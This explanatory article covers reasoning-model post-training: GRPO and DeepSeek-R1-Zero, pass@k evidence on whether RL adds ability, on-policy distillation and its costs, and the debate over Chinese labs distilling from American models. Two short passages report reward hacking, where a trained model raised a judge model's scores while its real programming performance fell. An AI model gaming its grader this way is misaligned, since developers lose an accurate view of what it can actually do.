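A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on training, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so developers want problems that the model solves only some of the time.

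The update itself adjusts the weights to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function limits how much a single batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, for example, the objective stops improving once a correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, or a wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, with strength $\beta$. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change substantially over a full run.

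GRPO also saves memory. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained, and the final reward is hard to predict when a long trace may reverse course halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning but did much worse with a common default setting.

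### Reasoning without worked examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best evidence that a model can be trained to reason without any example traces. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, its own 671-billion-parameter base model, using GRPO without supervised fine-tuning first. It used a short template to prompt the model to give its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded only correct answers and adherence to the template's format.

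The run raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over 16 answers. It lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers, much like DeepSeek's run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The traces also grew longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both scores and answer lengths jumped.

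R1-Zero was a poor product, however. It mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, was hard to read, and scored 46.6 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions, against 83.3 for the finished R1. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on several thousand R1-Zero traces that human annotators and the V3 chat model had rewritten to be readable. It then did a round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a larger set of examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Most of this work improved the model's behaviour and general usefulness. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and four points lower on the GPQA science questions.

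The need for automatic checks also limits what the method can teach. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. For helpfulness it had to use another model as the judge, and in one experiment the judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell, a failure known as reward hacking. Software engineering has usable tests, but they take a long time to run, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning there. R1 scored 49.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming fixes, and V3 scored 42.0. That gain is small compared with the one in mathematics, and long programming jobs are closer to what many buyers of frontier models want.

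### What DeepSeek's $294,000 paid for

When *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that this work cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The R1-Zero run accounted for $202,000 of that, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. The further training that produced R1 took 41,000 chip-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000.

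That is the price of turning an existing base model into a reasoning model. It excludes the cost of V3-Base, which DeepSeek pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its pre-training would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 in total. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that most of the computing went into the base model.

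The $294,000 figure also leaves out DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, some of which failed, and the salaries of the people who ran them. American agencies have objected to DeepSeek's cost figure. For a rival who downloads V3-Base, though, $294,000 is closer to the true cost, because DeepSeek has already paid for the pre-training and published its recipe. The rival would still need several hundred chips and engineers who can run them efficiently.

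Even when reasoning is cheap to add, it makes a model more expensive to run, because the developer pays for longer answers every time someone uses it. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 per cent, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent.

### Smaller reinforcement-learning runs

Open developers soon repeated the R1-Zero recipe at a much smaller scale. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the resulting models. SimpleRL-Zoo trained Qwen and Llama base models with GRPO on two standard sets of mathematics problems, with correctness as the only reward. Code-R1 trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 programming problems for 832 steps. On AIME 2024, two other models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, initially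 scored nearly 30 per cent higher than their base models.

One project, R1-V, advertised in its title that it had improved a vision-language model for less than $3. Such a price normally covers only the chips for the last stage of training, and the starting model often contributes more to the result than that stage. DeepCoder-14B's developers, for example, claimed that it reached the level of OpenAI's o3-mini at programming. Its reinforcement learning started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had pre-trained and DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples distilled from its own R1 model.

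Yue and colleagues also ran their own small experiment, with 2,000 competition problems and eight answers to each. The model's success rate on its training problems rose from 26.1 per cent to 42.5 per cent. These results all date from early 2025 and should not be compared with today's leading models. They remain useful because outsiders could examine the models before and after training.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

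Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had taught these models anything new. An ordinary test score cannot settle this, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks the same as one that never could. They therefore used a measure called pass@k. The model gets $k$ attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success is

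$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 11 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model only the first.

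Yue and colleagues consistently found that the trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The results were similar on programming and visual problems. In their own training run, the one-attempt score kept rising while the score for 256 attempts fell.

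A model given hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

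They also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. These solutions were about as predictable as the more likely of the base model's own. This fits the idea that training had made existing lines of reasoning more common, although the comparison used only two AIME problems.

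Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can give a student new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as developers were then using it, worked within the limits of the base model. (As in DeepSeek's own comparison, the distilled student also had the benefit of R1's training.)

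The s1 and LIMO papers reach a similar view of fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained s1, think the base model had already seen a lot of reasoning in its pre-training data, and that their thousand examples merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, treats the result as proof that reasoning is latent in the pre-trained weights. "Proof" is too strong, because Gemini's traces could also have taught the student something, though seven chip-hours of training probably could not have taught it much mathematics.

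R1-Zero does not settle the question either, because DeepSeek says V3-Base had seen a significant amount of reasoning in its pre-training data, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's trial on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model matters because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before output from OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, could have appeared on the web. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So a model can learn to reason at greater length without copying a reasoning model, though the result was far weaker than R1-Zero. DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring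 it out.

Some Qwen models have also been found to improve under spurious rewards, which are unrelated to whether the answer is right. Such rewards cannot teach a model which solutions are correct, so the improvement must come from habits the model already has. Much of the research on cheap post-training uses Qwen models, so its recipes may do much less for models with different pre-training.

Opposing researchers, including the team behind ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reply that short training runs can't settle the question. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per question from eight to 32, the trained model did slightly better at high $k$, but the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much more training would reverse the result. Their main experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and problems that the model answers in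 a single turn. They suggest that larger runs, better exploration and tasks in which the model acts over many turns might produce new abilities. The dispute was still going on in June 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, usually a planned progression from easier to harder problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

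On the evidence so far, small training budgets mostly draw out ability the base model already has, but the added reliability is valuable in itself. A customer who cannot check answers cannot use a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish about 11 per cent of ten-step jobs without an error. At 95 per cent per step, it will finish about 60 per cent. A developer could reasonably call that a new capability, even if the base model could already do each step some of the time.

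Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms by measuring the gap between the trained model's score with one attempt and the base model's score with 256 attempts. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so better methods could get much more from the same open-weight models without new pre-training.

### Starting from a weak base model

To test the effect of a weaker starting point, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer one, but its pre-training included less high-quality mathematics and code. The older model scored 10.0 per cent on AIME, against 57.1 for the newer one, and about 60 per cent on MATH-500, against 94.8. The two models probably differed in post-training too, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap.

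If cheap training only brings out abilities the base model already has, a weak base model limits how capable the trained model can become. More reinforcement learning will make the model more consistent at what it can already do, and then stop helping. To get further, the developer has to distil from a stronger model or find a better base model.

Longer training may raise the limit on what a weak model can learn, but the model still has trouble getting started. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct answer in only about 15 per cent of groups of 16. At one success in a thousand, that falls to 1.6 per cent, so nearly all the computing goes to groups that teach the model nothing. DeepSeek ran into this difficulty in its early, failed attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter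 models, and it advises other researchers to use large, capable base models for reinforcement learning from scratch.

The developer can ease the problem by starting with simpler questions, or by training the model on a few thousand example traces before reinforcement learning begins. Using traces is quicker, but the developer then needs a teacher model again. Downloading a stronger base model is usually the cheapest solution, if someone has published one.

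## Using a stronger model to grade the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher grades every token of it. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but gives only one score for each. Training on a teacher's text gives guidance at every token, but only on passages the student did not write. Several leading open-weight developers now use on-policy distillation. Customers of closed models mostly cannot, because the providers withhold the token probabilities it requires.

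### Why copying breaks down on long tasks

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and this matters more as answers get longer.

Lambert illustrates the problem in his lecture with a result from imitation learning, in which a student program learns by copying an expert. If the student departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, its total loss over $L$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon L^2$. If it also learns from the expert how to continue after its own mistakes, the loss grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon L$.

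Suppose a student makes a mistake once every 10,000 tokens on average, and each mistake spoils every token after it. A 1,000-token answer will contain about 48 spoiled tokens on average, and a 10,000-token answer about 3,700, more than a third of the text. If the student recovered immediately from each mistake, the longer answer would contain an average of one spoiled token. Lambert calls this more of an analogy than a theorem for language models, but it explains why copying works better for short chat replies than for long programming jobs.

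### How the teacher grades each token

Thinking Machines described a simple version of the method in October 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*. Each round has four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and the software records the probability it would have given each of the same tokens.
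3. The software compares the two probabilities at every position.
4. Training makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the teacher rated higher than the student did, and less likely to write the others.

Over many rounds this reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

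Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. The divergence is zero when the two match. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises the forward version, which swaps $p_S$ and $p_T$ and pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might write. The reverse version penalises the student only for tokens that it is likely to write but that have low probability under the teacher.

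The software need not add up the whole vocabulary, because the one token the student wrote gives an unbiased estimate. Its advantage is

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$$

and takes the place of the advantage that GRPO would give to the whole answer. In the earlier example, a teacher and a half-trained student had to continue "She poured the tea into the":

| Student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
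|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 57.6% | 86.7% | +0.41 |
| mug | 21.2% | 11.7% | −0.59 |
| shoe | 21.2% | 1.6% | −2.59 |

Averaging the advantages by the student's probabilities and reversing the sign gives a reverse KL of 0.44.

Suppose the student writes a 500-token solution with one bad step. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information, and training lowers the probability of all 500 tokens, including the sound ones. The teacher instead grades each of the 500 tokens separately. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst grades to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It did not penalize the final answer, which was wrong but followed predictably from the working. The grades therefore measure how closely the student resembles the teacher, and only indirectly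 whether the student is correct.

The method can adjust only what the student already writes some of the time, so Thinking Machines and Alibaba's Qwen team both first fine-tuned their students on model-written answers.

### The measured savings

The Qwen team compared the method with reinforcement learning in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both runs started from a small model that had already learned from a teacher's text.

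| Further training | Chip-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |

Thinking Machines got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Fine-tuning on 400,000 examples brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70 per cent. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching the same score with more fine-tuning instead would have taken nine times as much computing, or 30 times as much counting the computing the teacher needs to write the examples. It did not run the longer fine-tuning, but extrapolated the trend from the first 400,000 examples to two million.

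In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and Thinking Machines estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute. It attributes the difference to the fact that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, which a student can then copy without repeating the search.

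All these figures leave out the cost of training the teacher. They show how cheaply a developer can transfer an ability from a model that already has it, but the developer still needs a suitable teacher.

### Several teachers for one student

Training one model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and instruction-following at the same time is difficult because progress in one subject can undo progress in another. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Xiaomi's solution. Xiaomi fine-tunes one model, makes several copies and trains each copy by reinforcement learning in a single subject. The fine-tuned model then answers prompts from every subject, and the copy trained in that subject acts as the teacher and grades each answer.

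Ma and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much of the gap between the starting model and its specialists each method closed. On-policy distillation closed 94 per cent, and reinforcement learning on all subjects together closed 88. Fine-tuning on the specialists' text closed 82 per cent overall. It matched the specialist at following instructions but closed only 65 per cent of the gap in software engineering, where a task could run to 50 turns. The argument about compounding errors predicts this weakness on long tasks. On-policy distillation's advantage over other methods may be less secure, since *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned training on teachers' text did just as well.

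When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 to 51.6 per cent. The specialist had raised it to 65.3. This failure is their most important result for anyone hoping to learn from a rival's model. When the training used the larger model's 64 most likely tokens at each position, the score fell to 0.4. The larger model's probabilities were too different from the student's, with an initial divergence of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

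A larger teacher can still work. The Qwen team used the same 235-billion-parameter model to teach its small models, after first fine-tuning them on its teachers' outputs, which probably brought the students' probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the two models need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must have something new to offer.

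### Combining the teacher with a reward

A student tends to stop improving once it resembles the teacher, because the teacher's grades reward resemblance. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation improved students quickly and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving them. Combining the two training signals did not help much.

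Their alternative uses the reward to judge whether an answer is good, and uses the teacher only to divide the reward for a correct answer among its tokens. Tokens that the teacher favours get a larger share. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 59.0 per cent over ten mathematics benchmarks with this method, against 57.4 with reinforcement learning and 56.0 with on-policy distillation. For DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 40.0, 36.9 and 35.3, in the same order. Wang and colleagues present the smaller model as a test of teaching across model families, although both it and its teacher descend from Qwen models.

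Other hybrids from 2026 also combine the teacher's grade with a reward for the outcome. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a large Xiaomi model, simply adds the two. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each of the teacher's suggestions by its effect on the student's chance of success, which helps when the teacher's way of solving a problem is too hard for the student to follow.

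### What a closed service withholds

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student chose. Anyone can compute this with an open-weight teacher, but most closed services do not provide it. The two models must also split text into tokens the same way, which models from rival developers rarely do.

The method can work with as little as one number from the teacher for each token, as *Motif 3* (2026) describes. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that uses the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which takes far more computing resources. If a closed model doesn't provide at least the one number, a distiller cannot use the method on it.

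A developer can also train a model without a stronger teacher. In Lambert's account of Composer 2.5, Cursor's programming model, a judge checks the model's attempts for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model then learns to reproduce what it wrote with the hint when the hint is absent. *RELAY* (2026) applies a similar idea to written answers. Its teacher is a copy of the starting model that can see the marking criteria.

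### Marking against a rubric

A closed model can still grade finished answers. The developer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, and the closed model scores the student's answers against it. The scores serve as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. This is most useful for work that no program can check, such as essays or advice.

Suppose the student writes four summaries of a court judgment. The rubric gives three points for the outcome and two for the main reason, and deducts two for an invented fact. The first summary earns all five points. The second leaves out the reason and gets three. The third gives the outcome and the reason but invents a fact, so it also gets three. The fourth has both faults and gets one. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The student learns nothing from the second and third summaries, although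 each had a different and easily corrected fault. The closed model may have detected both faults, but the score does not record which one each summary had.

Rubric marks are also noisy. Lambert notes in his lecture that language models are inconsistent judges and tend to favour their own writing. DeepSeek's experience with reward hacking shows that a student can learn to get higher marks from a judge while getting worse at the task.

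### Do closed models matter during reinforcement learning?

Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (July 2026) that distillation had become more valuable as reinforcement learning grew more important. He wrote that Chinese developers can use frontier models as teachers instead of building training environments from scratch. He thought this was a big reason their models cost less to develop, though he did not attribute all their success to it.

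Lambert replied that distillation does not work that way. He said that grading during reinforcement learning is messy, that the gain would be small, and that nobody could afford to use a model like Anthropic's Fable for it. He thinks distillation matters mainly in the earlier fine-tuning, and that it contributes proportionally less to the final result as developers do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, but Lambert thinks there were too few samples to have had much effect.

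The cost argument is weaker than he suggests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million answers. If each had 8,800 tokens, roughly R1's average on competition problems, a grader could read them all for about $233,000 at the $5 per million tokens that Stratechery gives for OpenAI's Sol. That is slightly more than the chip cost DeepSeek reported for the run. Sending the grader only the final answers, at 700 tokens each, would cost about $19,000, plus about $32,000 if it wrote 200 tokens on each. Today's runs are larger and Fable's price may differ, but a well-funded company could afford to grade at least part of its training this way.

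Published recipes support Lambert more clearly on who does the teaching:

| Model | Teacher or grader | What the student gets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, small models | Larger Qwen3 models | Full token probabilities |
| Qwen3, general reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-72B, for tasks with a reference answer | A score |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Its own specialists | Token grades plus a reward |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve of its own specialists | Full token probabilities |
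| Motif 3 | Its own specialists | One number per token |

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the other models trained with multi-teacher distillation. The absence of closed teachers from these recipes is weak evidence that none were used, because a company that broke a rival's terms of service would be unlikely to say so in a technical report. Stronger evidence is that the method needs token probabilities and works best with teachers close to the student, and a closed rival's model meets neither condition.

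Outside models do appear earlier in the process. Before any specialist existed, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model partly on text from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Thompson's example, that Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models to get reinforcement learning started, also concerns this early stage. His point about environments is harder to test. An environment includes tasks, tools and a way of checking the result, and a grader replaces only the check. A closed model could also help write the tasks and rubrics, but none of these recipes measures how much that would save.

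Writers disagree about how much closed American models contributed to Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says they contributed to "a relatively small degree" at most. The LessWrong essay *on kimi k3 its capabilities and related discontents* considers distillation from Claude clearly part of the explanation for K3's capabilities, though nowhere near all of it, and suspects that much of that distillation was from Fable. Lambert, of Interconnects, thinks Fable arrived too late to matter. Both writers are inferring from timing and performance, since neither could see Moonshot's training data.

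Lambert suggests that the samples in Anthropic's allegation may have been used to bootstrap an internal model. If that model was a judge, a developer would need the closed model only for a modest set of example grades and could then grade millions of answers on its own machines. This would avoid most of the cost, but the judge would still be noisy and the student would still get only a score.

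## How much compute and time distillation saves

Training a student on a teacher's text takes very little compute compared with training either model from scratch. The saving looks very large if someone else has already pre-trained the student, but much smaller if the distiller has to do that too. The policy dispute is about how much sooner a company catches up because it can buy a rival's outputs, which is harder to measure.

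### What one run costs

For a distillation run about the size of the one that produced DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, four billion tokens of the teacher's text would cost $80,000. This illustrative estimate assumes $20 per million tokens, a round number rather than any provider's price.

By the usual rules of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to train on one. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) splits the cost of distillation in this way, into the teacher's writing and the student's training. One training pass by the student takes

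$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. The chip costs in the table assume Nvidia H100s that rent for $2 an hour and run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Step | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes 4 billion tokens (if the teacher is R1) | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | $80,000, at the assumed price |
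| Student trains on them once | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | $1,100 in chip rental |
| Student's own pre-training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.9 million in chip rental |
| All of R1's training, on Epoch AI's estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million in chip rental |

One training pass takes about one five-thousandth of the computing that went into R1. Even with three passes, the most DeepSeek made, the chips would cost little more than $3,000, so the distiller spends nearly all its money on the teacher's text. But Alibaba had already used about 4,500 times as much computing as one pass to pre-train the student. A developer who also had to do the pre-training would need about 88 per cent of R1's total computing, and the saving of about 12 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

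The pre-training figure assumes that Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, a number that fits Epoch AI's compute estimates for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models in the same series.

A measured case is close to the example. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), a paper on on-policy distillation between model families, estimates that fine-tuning on a teacher's text takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations to reach 40.5 per cent on AIME 2024, split almost equally between teacher and student. This estimate is partly extrapolated. On-policy distillation reached the same score with about 4 per cent of the compute, but it requires token probabilities, which closed services withhold.

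Distillation can also reduce the compute needed for pre-training, but only for a developer with free use of the teacher. The team behind Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, distilled three small models from its own larger one. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that these trained on 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion and used two to ten times less compute than comparable small models. The comparison excludes the teacher's training, which took more than eight times the compute of all three students together. The method would be impractical for an API customer. At $20 per million tokens, 1.7 trillion tokens would cost $34 million, and the largest Apertus student has only 4 billion parameters.

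### Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency gain

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could still compete at the frontier. Several Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

Epoch AI measures the value of distillation as a gain in compute efficiency. A threefold gain means a developer reaches the same capability with a third of the compute. A gain closes the gap between a follower and a leader only if it helps the follower more, and buying the leader's outputs is one of the few methods that plausibly does so. New algorithms help both, and the companies with the most compute have produced many of the important ones.

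The saving depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the distilled models reached scores on GPQA, a science test, that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training. On MATH, the saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds the difference suspicious, and it probably reflects the training data, about half of which was mathematics. A developer who wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more than one who wants a model that is good at everything. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, a White House memo on Chinese distillation makes a similarly narrow claim, that distilled models match large American systems on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

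Epoch AI has two pieces of evidence on how much distillation saves for broad ability, and calls both shoddy. One is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with many other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. The other is OpenAI's "mini" models, which run fast enough to suggest they have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

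The second comparison probably overstates how well an outside distiller would do, because an outsider lacks OpenAI's full access to the teacher. Voters may also miss differences in accuracy, as the raters of early ChatGPT imitations did.

From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation gives a several-fold gain in broad ability. With a threefold gain, for example, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing would perform like one with three tenths, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The follower still has to build training environments and do its own reinforcement learning. The leader can also keep its strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers, which leaves the follower with a weaker model to distill from. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, so learning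 from the frontier has not spared them trial and error.

A compute saving can be converted roughly into time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023, a threefold saving equals about 13 months of progress. The real figure is probably lower, because a follower with a growing budget could also catch up by buying more compute. A company limited by engineers or training environments rather than compute would also gain less time.

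### How much text the accused developers collected

When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026, it gave the number of exchanges they had with Claude, but not the length of those exchanges. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, most of them MiniMax's. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange and rounded the number of exchanges down, which gives about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone.

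Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The Olmo 3 team, which included him, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he considers a set ten times larger quite reasonable. At the assumed $20 per million, 400 billion tokens, 20 times the Olmo 3 set, would cost $8 million. Training the example's student on them once would take 7.7 × 10²² operations, about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a frontier-scale model.

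DeepSeek's share was far smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. At the same assumed length, those exchanges total 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's own distilled models became strong at mathematics after training on only slightly more than 4 billion tokens, so a few billion can matter if they all teach one skill to a model that lacks it. But DeepSeek's exchanges covered general reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions, and the company already had a strong reasoning model, so Lambert's judgement still seems right.

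These numbers cover only the accounts that Anthropic found. The same developers may have used other accounts or other American models, and most of the text they bought may not have gone into training directly. According to Lambert, much distillation uses a strong model to clean and rework existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones.

### A main cause or a useful start

American officials put the effect much higher than Lambert does. In a November 2026 Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they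 nor the official offered a measurement.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is common. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and then reuses it many times.

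Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on similar literature and goes further, calling distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. It argues that step-by-step reasoning is the most expensive ability to build and so the most worth copying. Papers like these are good evidence of what researchers tried but weak evidence of how much the leading commercial models gained, because most academic projects train smaller models and rarely compare the result with what the same effort would have achieved without an American teacher model.

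Lambert himself gives a better argument that the effect is large. Chinese developers have money but cannot buy enough chips, and every token from a rival's API was computed on someone else's chips. Olmo 3's developers spent millions of chip-hours generating synthetic data. A company that buys the data instead can use its own chips for reinforcement learning. Lambert also points out that evading a ban on API accounts is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

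He still does not consider distillation crucial to these companies' post-training. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was, in his view, better than any other model at working through long tasks with tools, and so worth copying, but he expected other models to catch up within months.

The worked examples that prepare a model for reinforcement learning can also come from human experts. American developers buy many of theirs from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Interconnected, a newsletter separate from Lambert's whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, reports that China has no comparable industry. One team there tried local suppliers and found the quality too poor to use. Distillation fills the gap, mainly for independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Developers inside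 large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi can use data from the rest of the business.

Interconnected concludes that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, because supplying data is a low-margin business that new firms can easily enter. Without a teacher model, a developer can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct answers and repeat. This takes more compute than distillation and, like reinforcement learning, fails on problems the model never solves, which are the ones where a teacher helps most.

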